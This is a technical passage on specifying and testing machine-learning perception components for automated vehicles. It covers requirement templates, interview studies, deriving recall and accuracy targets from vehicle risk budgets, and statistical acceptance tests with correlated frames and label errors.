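Companies can also write the crossing requirement in quite different forms. The numbers in these examples are made up, except the distances in the first.

| Form | The requirement in this form |
|---|---|
| Template sentence | When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall report each pedestrian on it or within one metre of it. |
| Scenario | The car approaches at 50 km/h at dusk. A child steps onto the crossing from behind a parked van. The detector reports the child within 0.3 seconds of half the child's body becoming visible. |
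| Table | Up to 30 metres: 99% of pedestrians by day, 98% at dusk. From 30 to 50 metres: 97% by day, 94% at dusk. |
| Performance indicator | Recall of at least 97% up to 50 metres, with at most one false report per 1,000 images. |
| Robustness tolerance | Recall does not fall when frost changes the image by no more than people can tolerate. |
| Data | The detector's output agrees with the labels on an agreed set of 20,000 images, apart from an agreed share of errors. |

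**Template sentences.** The first example follows EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Alistair Mavin and colleagues developed at Rolls-Royce. EARS offers a few sentence patterns with fixed keywords, such as "when" for an event, "while" for a state and "if … then" for unwanted behaviour. RQ1 has the same structure. A tester can learn from such a sentence which component must do what, and when, but not how often it may fail. In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), engineers write in restricted English with set places for the condition, component, timing and response, and the tool translates each sentence into logic that other software can check. The check can reveal a contradiction between two time limits. But "pedestrian present" is either true or false in that logic, and somebody still has to decide which it is for each image.

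**Scenarios.** A tester can stage a scenario on a track or in a simulator and get a clear pass or fail. But a scenario in which a child steps into the road at one point doesn't cover a child who steps out one metre further along. Engineers can reduce such gaps by varying the scenario systematically, as the SMIRK team did with the speed, direction and starting position of each figure. That gave 616 scenarios per figure and 4,928 in all, for a road with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

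*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that a perception specification give the detection range for each driving scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing, and list features that make people harder to see, such as poor light, clothing and objects in the way. A table suits this well. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) compares six existing approaches, from plain language to formal methods, and proposes a new tabular one. A table's main advantage for a buyer is that good results by day cannot make up for bad ones at dusk. But each additional feature multiplies the number of cells, and the tester needs enough images for every one.

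A single performance figure, such as recall, makes it easy to compare suppliers of a pedestrian detector, but it doesn't show which pedestrians the detector misses. The figure also means little until the companies agree on the test images, the threshold and how closely a predicted box must match the labelled one, because two suppliers can both truthfully claim 97% recall after making different choices about these.

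**Robustness tolerances.** *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that engineers can express robustness to small image changes in exact mathematics, but not the requirement to detect all and only the things that matter for driving. They must still decide how large a change the model has to tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set this limit by testing people. They showed about 2,000 participants photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they saw a car. Some photographs had one of eight artificial changes, such as frost, blur or noise. Hu and colleagues rated the visible effect of each change from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. For frost this was 0.84, so a model has to be at least as accurate on photographs with frost up to that level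 as on the originals.

The paper also defines a version that needs no labels, because it compares the model's answers before and after the change, whether or not they are correct. This would suit a manufacturer with thousands of hours of unlabelled video. Neither version is enough by itself. In a worked example from the paper, a model that recognises only one in three of the original images passes the accuracy version, because it also recognises one in three of the brightened ones. A detector that never reports anyone would pass the version without labels. The limits also depend on the images. With much smaller pictures, the limit for frost dropped from 0.84 to 0.61. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera, and with pedestrians instead of cars.

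The white paper on certified systems argues that the dataset must count as part of the specification and be as correct, complete and consistent as the rest. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) says that the data could be considered detailed requirements. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), developers of systems based on language models increasingly write requirements directly as reference datasets, scoring rules and thresholds, and run them as tests throughout the system's life.

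Salay and Czarnecki disagree that a training set can replace a specification. A training set is finite and may not be representative, whereas a specification also covers cases that nobody has collected. Training also fits the model to its training images, so good results on them prove little. Their objection is convincing against using data as the whole specification, but not against using it as one part, which they recommend themselves. The supplier also needs to see the data to know what the manufacturer wants, but it can then train on any test images it has seen. The manufacturer can avoid this by collecting one large set, giving the supplier part of it and keeping the rest for testing.

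No single form is sufficient, so a purchase specification will normally combine several. Mattioli and colleagues check the combination with a simple rule that a requirement on the model, the data or both must cover each requirement from the larger system. The SMIRK team's table for this check shows, for example, that no data requirement supports the limit on misses in five consecutive images, so only the model and its tests can support it.

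### What engineers say they do

Three interview studies describe how companies actually write these requirements.

Heyn and colleagues, who recorded the complaint about never missing a single pedestrian, interviewed 19 people in seven groups between December 2021 and April 2022. They then discussed the results in a workshop with 25 people from industry, five of whom they had already interviewed. Participants said that nobody could define success for a model, so they could not work out how precise the labels had to be. Manufacturers press suppliers for better-defined quality measures, and one interviewee who had been asked for them admitted that they were very hard to come up with.

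*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people, including two academic researchers. The participating companies came from the automotive industry, telecommunications and other fields. The study identifies 17 challenges in six groups. Six interviewees said they had no requirements for the variety of the data or no way of telling when the data were complete. One had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another pointed out that ISO 26262 sets failure rates for hardware but not for software. The later ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill this gap.

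Saeeda, Rohacova and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts from one manufacturer, its suppliers and research for *Requirements Representations in Machine Learning-Based Automotive Perception Systems Development for Multi-party Collaboration*. These companies rely on natural language, ODDs and performance indicators. A master's thesis by two of them, Jakobsson and Rohacova, appears to describe the same interviews in more detail. All the interviewees used natural language, sometimes in PDFs with pictures, because they could write almost any constraint in it and break it down as far as they needed. They set percentages for the models, but struggled to decide, as one of them put it, "how much is good enough", for example whether to require 90% or 95%.

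Many interviewees wanted a shared language, meaning common terms and descriptions for all companies in the supply chain. Jakobsson and Rohacova had planned to evaluate one, but the wider research project did not finish it in time. The language was hard to write because the companies were reluctant to reveal how their systems work.

The three studies agree, but they are not independent, because Hans-Martin Heyn and Eric Knauss took part in all of them and most of the evidence comes from the Swedish automotive industry. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports something similar. One interviewee said that companies have high-level measures for safety and comfort instead of a traditional specification. Another described running several detection algorithms in parallel so that no single algorithm has to meet an unrealistic requirement. This approach helps only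 if the algorithms don't all fail to detect the same people.

### Partnership or a fixed specification

Heyn and colleagues advise companies to avoid conventional purchasing for machine-learning components. One of their interviewees described the purchasing manager's dream, in which the manufacturer sends a drawing to five vendors and picks the cheapest. The interviewee said this was already hard with ordinary software and is impossible with machine learning. The companies learn which data they need, and where the limits of the ODD are, by training a model and looking at its mistakes. A requirement fixed on the first day will therefore be either wrong or too abstract to be useful. In a partnership, the companies can refine it after each round of training.

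There are still good reasons to want a fixed requirement. Vendors can compete on price only if they offer the same thing, and a manufacturer that has spent two years refining a model with one partner can hardly switch to another. Gauerhof and colleagues want verification to be an independent check against explicit safety requirements, which is difficult if the companies can adjust the requirement after seeing the result. And if engineers from both companies chose the data and the threshold together, each company can blame the other after an accident.

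Jakobsson and Rohacova's interviewees described both benefits and drawbacks of formal communication between companies. It makes clear who is responsible for what, lets developers concentrate on development and gives everyone a single contact for changes. But it also slows agreement, and developers who never deal with the requirements cannot easily spot a bad one. One interviewee described a "super cumbersome" process of going through a huge spreadsheet with the supplier and marking each requirement as accepted, rejected or in need of discussion.

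More recent interviews show a risk in constantly refining requirements. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies and three research institutes between March and June 2025. They found that models, sensors and regional rules change faster than the documents, until the written requirements no longer describe what the system does. They call this backlog requirements debt. Partners will build it up quickly if they agree on changes in meetings without writing them down, or if they sign a fixed specification and then depart from it without saying so.

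None of these studies compared projects that used a partnership with projects that used a fixed specification, so the case for either rests on experience and argument. The argument for partnership is strongest for what companies can learn only by training a model, such as the data requirements, the achievable error rates and the exact limits of the ODD. It is weak for the rest, because the manufacturer and supplier can agree at the start on the interface, the test procedure, who keeps the test images and who pays for changes. They can then refine the open requirements together until an agreed date, freeze them as a numbered version and have people who did not develop the model test it against that version.

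The manufacturer can also compare bidders before choosing a partner by running each one's existing model on the same unseen images from its own camera. It can then write the winner's score into the contract as the minimum that the model must still meet after joint refinement.

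## Deriving a model's performance targets from a vehicle hazard

A minimum score taken from the best bidder shows what suppliers can deliver, but not whether the car will be safe. For that, the manufacturer has to start from the harm the car could do and work out how often the model may be wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people rarely discuss this step in a way that can be traced back to the safety of the whole system. Two papers from 2025 try to derive numerical targets, one for keeping a car in its lane and the other for warning pilots who taxi towards a no-entry sign.

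### Dividing a risk budget

The manufacturer first sets the maximum acceptable rate of a dangerous event, for example one per 100 million hours of driving. This limit applies to the whole system, so if a failure of the camera, the model, the control software or the steering would cause the event on its own, the sum of their failure rates must stay within the limit. Engineers map these relationships in a fault tree, a diagram that traces the event back to the failures behind it. Where two parts must fail together to cause the event, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities only if the failures are independent.

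The fault tree does not determine how large each part's share of the budget should be. The manufacturer can split the budget equally or give more of it to the parts that are hardest to make reliable, usually perception. Increasing one supplier's share reduces another's, so it is best to settle the shares before signing the contracts.

Aviation engineers, like those who follow ISO 26262, have traditionally given such budgets only to hardware, as Pai explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). A trained model is software, and it will give the same answer every time it receives the same image. Pai nevertheless assigns it a probability of failure, because some images are more common than others:

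*P(failure) = the sum of Pr(x) over every image x that the model gets wrong,*

where *Pr(x)* is the probability that image *x* occurs in use. The same model can therefore have a higher failure probability in a snowy country than in a dry one, and a supplier can only promise a failure rate for a stated mix of conditions.

### The lane-centring example

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives a model's allowable error from the vehicle's. The car in the study is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a 3.7-metre-wide lane on a US highway. A trained model finds the lane markings in the camera image, a lane tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers.

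The probability that the car leaves its safe drivable area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The perception system's share of this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹. It must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. When the model finds no markings, the tracker can extrapolate from earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds. Shahbeigi and colleagues convert this into 94 frames, which implies a camera that records 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

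A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on either side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. The paper attributes the 0.66 to a calculation of the safe drivable area but does not show the calculation or explain the 143. The wording limits how long a large error may last, but not how large it may be. A two-metre error lasting 1.4 seconds would comply, although a controller that followed it could begin steering the car out of its lane.

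### The requirement template, field by field

Shahbeigi and colleagues first try an ordinary EARS sentence: when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the lane tracker. EARS sentences have no place for an error rate, so they extend the template in NASA's FRET tool with fields for a trained model's uncertainty. The condition and confidence value in this example are made up.

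| Field | What the engineer enters | Lane-centring example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | US highway, sunshine |
| Condition | The situation that makes it apply | When lane markings are visible, |
| Metric | A quantity that a tester can measure from the output | the sideways error of the detected markings |
| Relation | The comparison, after the word "shall" | shall not exceed |
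| Acceptance criteria | The threshold | 0.66 metres |
| Input number | The number of frames the tester looks at together | for more than 143 consecutive frames, |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may violate the requirement | with a probability below its share of the budget, |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | at 95% confidence |

The input number is probably the most useful addition, because it separates an isolated error from one that lasts long enough to matter. The confidence field needs more work because Shahbeigi and colleagues define it both as when the condition must hold, for example "≥90% of the time", and as the uncertainty about the requirement. A detector that stays within its limit 90% of the time is useless on a highway, but a test that shows a tiny failure rate with 90% confidence may be good evidence. A purchase specification should state which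 meaning applies.

They write four component requirements, which cover position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection. A 30 cm threshold keeps road debris and scraps of worn paint from counting as markings. Because a developer cannot train a model directly against such requirements, they translate them into four targets for the model:

- accuracy of at least 0.889;
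- recall above 0.910;
- precision above 0.995;
- a mean squared error below "0.66 m" for the position of correctly detected markings.

### Checking the derivation

The model's performance targets are derived from a limit on risk: the probability of a dangerously long run of bad frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. For runs without a detection, Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that the model may report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames. They do not show the calculation, but 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

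This calculation treats the frames as independent. At 100 frames a second, the car moves only 31 cm between frames, so consecutive images show almost the same piece of road. If the paint has worn away over 30 metres, the model may well miss it in all 94 frames. The figure of 0.798 therefore limits only runs of misses that happen by chance, not the runs with a shared cause, such as worn paint, that a manufacturer needs to worry about.

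The units also do not match, because 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability for one particular set of 94 frames and an hour contains 360,000 frames. Even if the frames were independent, a run would start about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once in 22,000 hours, which is nearly 10,000 times the budget for the whole perception system. Lowering the limit from 0.798 to about 0.71 would fix this by bringing the rate down to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the assumption of independence is much harder to fix.

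Shahbeigi and colleagues account for dependence between failures in their accuracy target by assuming that failures become more likely, by a factor of 1.05, as a run continues. They conclude that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong, so accuracy must be at least 0.973. They give no formula, but multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the last, reproduces the 2.7%. However, the probabilities in that calculation exceed 1 from roughly halfway through the run, which is impossible. Other assumptions about the same 143 frames and the same limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ lead to very different targets.

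| Assumption about failures in consecutive frames | Largest permissible share of wrong frames | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86% | 0.14 |
| Each 5% more likely than the last, up to certainty | 24% | 0.76 |
| Each 5% more likely than the last, with no upper limit | 2.7% | 0.973 |
| All 143 frames fail together or not at all | 0.00000006% | practically 1 |

The required accuracy depends almost entirely on how the model's failures cluster, which engineers can learn only from recordings of the model itself running on real roads.

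The chosen target of 0.889 is not in the table. Shahbeigi and colleagues arrive at it by balancing 0.973 against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", so it is a matter of engineering judgement and no longer follows from the 10⁻⁸. The lower target allows 111 wrong frames in every 1,000 instead of 27. They don't name the mitigations or calculate what they contribute. If the lane tracker is supposed to compensate for the additional errors, the manufacturer has to make that a requirement on the tracker, or its supplier may never hear of it. Validation results are a poor reason for lowering a target, because meeting a target that was adjusted to the model's results doesn't show that those results are good enough.

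The recall and precision targets come from the two limits of 0.798 and 2.7%. A model that meets both targets has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so it also meets the separate accuracy requirement. But meeting both targets does not guarantee that the model is wrong in less than 2.7% of frames. If nearly every frame contains a marking, a model with a recall of 0.91 is wrong in about 9% of frames. It stays below 2.7% only if more than 70% of frames contain no marking, and lane centring is unlikely to be used on such a highway.

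The last target has the wrong unit, since a mean squared error of distances is in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 m², the typical error can be 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. If the limit is instead the square of 0.66 metres, about 0.44 m², the typical error is right, but the model could still be perfect in 90% of frames and two metres off in the rest, and those bad frames could be consecutive. Measuring the longest run of frames with an error above 0.66 metres would test the actual perception requirement.

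Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that statistics cannot cover every failure. A blind spot can make the model fail every time a particular situation occurs, so developers have to find and remove such failures. They add that any reproducible failure during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and restarts the safety process. This rule is sensible for a programming error, but every failure of a trained model can be reproduced with the same image. Applied literally, the rule would restart the process at the first missed marking, even though the recall target allows the model to miss up to 9% of markings. The companies would need to agree which failures count, for example any run of failures longer than the limit or any group with a recognisable common cause.

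The case study offers a useful pattern for linking requirements, but it does not show that a model with these scores would keep a car in its lane with no more than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. It leaves the full derivations, the confidence field and the comparison with FRET to a follow-up paper, which does not appear to have been published by December 2026. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, an earlier survey by two of the same researchers, Shahbeigi and Hawkins, does not specifically address how to derive model requirements from a system's safety objectives, according to Pai.

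### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

Accuracy would be a poor measure of safety even if its target were correctly derived. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes how certain inputs expose a weakness in the model and produce a wrong output, which later processing may detect or compensate for. Whether the car can compensate depends on where the error occurs and how long it lasts.

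A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop if it starts braking half a second after detecting a pedestrian and decelerates at 5 m/s². Suppose its detector misses a man standing in the road from 60 metres away until the car is 30 metres from him. At 30 frames a second, the detector is wrong in about 65 frames, but the car still stops in time. Then a woman steps out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead, and the detector misses her until she is 20 metres away. It is wrong in about 22 frames, and the car hits her at about 28 km/h. The first error lowers the detector's accuracy three times as much as the second, although only the second leads to a collision.

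Whether a pedestrian is in the car's path matters as much as how far away they are. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may pose negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path can be catastrophic. They also say that the car may drift or leave the road if the model places a lane marking too close, detects one that isn't there or misses one, so these errors are more dangerous than placing a marking too far away. They say that these differences should guide the thresholds and the testing, yet their targets for accuracy, recall and precision count every mistake equally.

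Average accuracy also does not show how long errors last. At 100 frames a second, an accuracy of 0.889 allows almost 40,000 wrong frames an hour. If these came in runs just long enough to break the 143-frame limit, they could break it more than 270 times. Even at an accuracy of 0.973, they could break it 67 times.

One remedy is to give each error a weight that reflects its danger:

*weighted miss rate = sum of the weights of missed objects ÷ sum of the weights of all objects.*

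Suppose a test contains 100 pedestrians in the car's path, each with a weight of 10, and 900 on the pavement, each with a weight of 1. One detector misses 40 of the pedestrians on the pavement, and another misses 40 of those in the car's path. Both have a recall of 96%, but the weighted miss rate is 2% for the first and 21% for the second.

However, the weights are open to dispute, and a supplier can improve the score by getting better at easy cases. If 9,000 people were on the pavement instead of 900 and the second detector found all of them, its weighted rate would drop to 4%, but it would still miss 40 of the 100 people in the road. Weights are better for deciding where to improve a model than for deciding whether to accept it. For acceptance, the manufacturer can set a separate limit for people in the car's path, within the distance at which the car must react, and count a failure only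 when the detector does not find the person in time.

### Pai's method

Pai derives the target for a single image from the probability of failing over a whole sequence. The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance permits up to one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree from an earlier study allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the machine-learning component fails to detect. An aircraft passes two of these signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this allocation to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

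The aircraft taxies at up to 30 knots (56 km/h), and the detector has to work from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the detector processes 12 images. Software that checks the model's output confirms the sign if the model has found it in any 6 or more of the 12 images. The warning therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more.

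If *p* is the probability of missing the sign in one image and the images are independent, the probability of a failed warning is

*P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12,*

where *C(12, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result is exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires *p* to be at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. At that value, a warning would fail about once in 20,000 signs.

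The required recall depends on the confirmation rule. A rule of 5 detections out of 12 would require a recall of about 0.83, and a rule of 7 out of 12 would require about 0.92. A more lenient rule lowers the recall the model supplier must achieve but lets more false alarms through. The earlier study of the same system combined a rule of 5 out of 12 with a miss rate of up to 0.19, which means a recall as low as 0.81. This is only slightly below the required 0.83, but by Pai's formula the system would miss twice as many signs as the target allows.

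Pai concedes that the images are not independent, since they show the same sign moments apart. Pai argues that assuming independence is acceptable when writing the requirements but not when verifying them. Testers must use realistic, correlated sequences and check every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the component as a whole. Pai also contends that random failures lie between the best and worst possible behaviour, and that any model that meets the requirements will therefore meet the safety objective.

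The recall requirement cannot support that conclusion by itself. A detector that always finds nine signs out of ten, but never finds the tenth because it is faded, has a recall of 0.9. It still fails to warn the pilot at one sign in ten, which is 500 times too often. If the detector either succeeds on all 12 images of a sign or fails on all of them, the recall has to be 0.9998. Testing the whole component against its limit would expose the problem if the test included thousands of separate signs. However, a company that supplies only the model, without the confirmation software, may have agreed only to the recall requirement. The manufacturer should therefore also limit how often the model may miss the same sign in 7 of 12 images.

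Another of Pai's requirements could cause an argument between the companies. It limits the share of missed images in a sequence to 0.187, the average plus one standard deviation. Three misses in 12 images exceed this limit, although the confirmation rule allows six. A model that just meets the recall requirement would exceed the limit in about 11% of sequences, even if the images were independent.

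Pai calls this an initial method. It covers only missed signs, and Pai says the current requirements are too optimistic without requirements on false detections. The method also assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view resembles the sign. A car without an attentive driver would need a much lower failure probability than this warning system, and a wrong assumption about independence can do more damage when the target is lower. An advantage over the lane-centring case is that anyone can recalculate most of Pai's figures from the stated assumptions, so a supplier who disagrees can say exactly where.

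### One failure per 10,000 hours

A new international project also plans to divide a vehicle-level figure among AI components. CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a September report by the Chinese state broadcaster, says that experts from China and the United States will jointly lead the work, with specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries taking part. China has not previously led an international standard on AI safety in vehicles. CRI does not give the project's official title, so it is unclear how the project relates to the technical report on methods and metrics that DIN lists.

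Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told CRI that the failure rate for automated driving may be at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers then have to divide this figure among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. The project is also meant to cover requirements for the system's architecture, model design, hardware and datasets. It would address the complaint by Werling and colleagues that existing standards do not explain how to derive a component's error rate from the vehicle's risk. However, the project has just begun, and CRI describes no method for dividing the figure.

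It is separate from China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), that standard requires manufacturers to run simulation, field and road tests.

One failure in 10,000 hours is a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, 10,000 times the 10⁻⁸ in the lane-centring case. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive one hour a day, it would mean ten failures a day instead of one every 1,000 days. The two rates may cover different events, so the comparison doesn't show that the Chinese figure is 10,000 times less safe. Shahbeigi and colleagues count each time a car leaves its safe drivable area. Li uses "failure rate" and "incident" in the interview without defining either. An incident could be a collision or a subsystem failure in which the car pulls over safely.

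A manufacturer can convert one kind of figure into the other only if it knows how often the failure leads to the harm:

*rate of harm = rate of failures × probability that a failure causes harm.*

If one failure in 10,000 makes the car leave its safe area, a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour is equivalent to a target of 10⁻⁸ departures per hour. If every failure does so, the first target allows 10,000 times as many departures as the second.

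The definition must also specify which hours count. A car that spends a tenth of its time in rain could fail once every 1,000 hours in the rain, never fail in dry weather and still meet a target of one failure per 10,000 hours on average. Li proposes dividing the target by scenario, which can prevent this if each scenario has its own limit. A supplier that receives only "10⁻⁴ per hour" for its detector would first have to ask what counts as a failure and which hours to include.

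## Testing whether a component meets a statistical requirement

The lane-centring study requires recall above 0.91. If a manufacturer copied that figure into its specification for a pedestrian detector, the supplier could not test even this simple requirement until the two companies had agreed which pedestrians to use, what counts as detecting one and how many misses would fail the test.

### What has to accompany the figure

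Recall depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose the detector finds 98% of pedestrians by day and 80% at dusk. If 30% of the test pedestrians appear at dusk, its recall is 0.926 and it meets the requirement, but if half of them do, its recall is 0.89 and it fails. The companies therefore have to describe the population of situations. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses an "operational slice", for example urban roads on a dry day, junctions with traffic lights, speeds of 10 to 15 m/s and one software version. Testers must then pick cases from the slice at random, because the calculations below do not work for images chosen for being interesting.

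The companies also have to agree on what to count. A pedestrian who is in view for three seconds appears in about 90 frames. If the detector misses the first ten, its recall is 89% counted by frames and 100% counted by people. Salako and Muhammad count each decision of the software, rather than each camera reading, as one trial. For automatic braking, the most useful unit is usually the encounter, in which the detector either finds one pedestrian in time or does not.

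A matching rule determines when a predicted box counts as a hit. Testers usually divide the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share by the total area they cover together. A box around only the upper half of a pedestrian scores 0.5. This is a hit if the minimum score is 0.5, but if the minimum is 0.7, the same box counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false report.

The last two items are the confidence level, which is how often the test procedure would give a correct bound if testers repeated it many times, and the decision rule. The decision rule fixes the number of cases, the number of errors allowed and what happens after a failed test. With all five, the requirement could read:

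*In 200 separate encounters, drawn at random from recordings of urban roads by day, the detector shall find at least 189 pedestrians before the car is 30 metres away, with a box overlap of at least 0.5. Passing shows a recall above 0.91 at 95% confidence.*

The test records should also distinguish misses from false alarms. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. Its overall error rate is 0.008%, but if only 100 of those decisions called for an intervention, it missed 2% of the necessary interventions. Salako and Muhammad show that records without each error's type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

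If a road recording shows the car braking and no collision following, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad propose using the data recorded before the car braked to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and judging whether braking was necessary by a rule that does not depend on the monitor's own score.

### What a test without failures can show

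The simplest decision rule allows no errors. If a detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians and the *n* pedestrians in the test are independent, it finds all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test has to be large enough that a detector exactly at the limit would pass only rarely, which at confidence level *C* means

*n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.*

For recall above 0.91 at 95% confidence, *p* is 0.09 and the formula gives −2.996 ÷ −0.0943 = 31.8, so 32 pedestrians are enough. For failures over time, the formula is

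*T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ,*

where *λ* is the highest acceptable failure rate and *T* the number of hours. At 95% confidence, this is about 3 ÷ *λ*.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Test needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Recall above 0.91 | 32 pedestrians |
| Precision above 0.995 | 598 reports |
| Fewer than one missed no-entry sign in 5,000 (Pai's limit) | 14,978 signs |
| Fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
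| Fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 300 million hours |

A supplier can do the first two tests in an afternoon if it has the labelled images. The fourth would take 30 cars 1,000 hours each, and the last would take 1,000 cars 34 years of driving day and night.

### Sharing the risk between buyer and seller

The test with 32 pedestrians protects the manufacturer well, because a detector with a recall of 0.91 passes it only 5% of the time. It is much less fair to the supplier, because a detector with a true recall of 0.92 meets the requirement but has only a 7% chance (0.92³²) of finding all 32 pedestrians, which it must do to pass. A detector needs a recall of 0.998 to pass 95% of the time, so a supplier that agrees to "recall above 0.91" with this test has in practice agreed to a much stricter requirement.

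Larger tests can allow some misses and still protect the manufacturer.

| Pedestrians | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at recall 0.91 | At recall 0.92 | At recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 5% | 7% | 19% |
| 200 | 11 | 5% | 12% | 70% |
| 470 | 31 | 4% | 15% | 95% |
| 8,400 | 712 | 5% | 95% | over 99% |

Reliably distinguishing a recall of 0.92 from one of 0.91 takes a test with 8,400 independent pedestrians, which is rarely worth the money. It is more practical for the companies to agree on two recall figures, one that the manufacturer must be able to reject, here 0.91, and a higher one that should nearly always pass, here 0.95. With 470 pedestrians, the manufacturer's risk of accepting a component at 0.91 and the supplier's risk of having one at 0.95 rejected are then each about 5% or less. The supplier knows that it should aim for 0.95, and the manufacturer knows what it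 gains from additional images.

Regulators use much smaller tests. UN Regulation No 171 covers systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises. The approval authority runs each basic track test at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, the authority repeats the test once. The car passes if two runs succeed. A system that behaves correctly with probability *s* on each run therefore passes with probability *s*²(3 − 2*s*). This is 97% at *s* = 0.9 and still 50% at *s* = 0.5.

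The manufacturer must also document that the system behaved as required in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. Nine successes in ten tests would meet this requirement, but at 95% confidence they only show that the success rate is above 61%. These rules make sense as a check on a manufacturer's declaration, especially since the authority chooses the test parameters and can ask for more runs. They would be a poor model for a purchase contract that has to establish an error rate.

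### Frames from the same clip

All these numbers assume independent cases, which neighbouring video frames are not, as in the lane-centring example. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

*effective number of cases = number of frames ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],*

where *m* is the number of frames per clip and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a clip are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 clips of 100 frames each and *ρ* = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so 10,000 frames count as about 198.

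If the detector makes no mistake in these frames, a supplier that treats them as independent can claim a recall above 0.9997. With 198 cases, the claim drops to 0.985. This figure is approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, not the chance of a perfect result. A test without misses also does not show how misses cluster, so the companies have to estimate *ρ* from earlier tests. Counting each clip as one case is safer and gives 0.97. If all 100 clips come from one evening's drive, they share the weather, the streets and the camera, so there may be fewer than 100 independent cases.

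Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures cluster in software generally. Software can fail across a range of similar inputs, and a vehicle that enters such a range tends to stay there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions can keep getting harder, as when the weather worsens.

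They also find that a test with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few. If consecutive results almost always match, a thousand successes may be little more evidence than one. A few isolated failures would show that the results vary, so the successes between them count as separate evidence. For the same reason, an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the software and doubts that the tests are independent can become even less confident after a long run of successes.

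### Wrong labels and reused test images

Annotators' mistakes matter most when the detector is good. If 1% of the labels in the precision test are wrong, a perfect detector would appear to make about six errors in 598 reports and would pass the test about once in 400 attempts. No test can confirm an error rate of 0.5% when 1% of its labels are wrong.

The usual remedy is for an expert to recheck every case where the detector and the label disagree. This corrects errors wrongly counted against the detector, but it misses cases where both are wrong in the same way, for instance because the annotators of the training and test images followed the same bad instruction. The expert therefore also needs to recheck a random sample of the cases where the detector and the label agree. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of those labels is wrong, the expert has to check 2,995 of them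 and find no mistakes. Salako and Muhammad do not account for uncertainty about the right answer in their calculations, so their bounds hold only if the labels are accurate enough.

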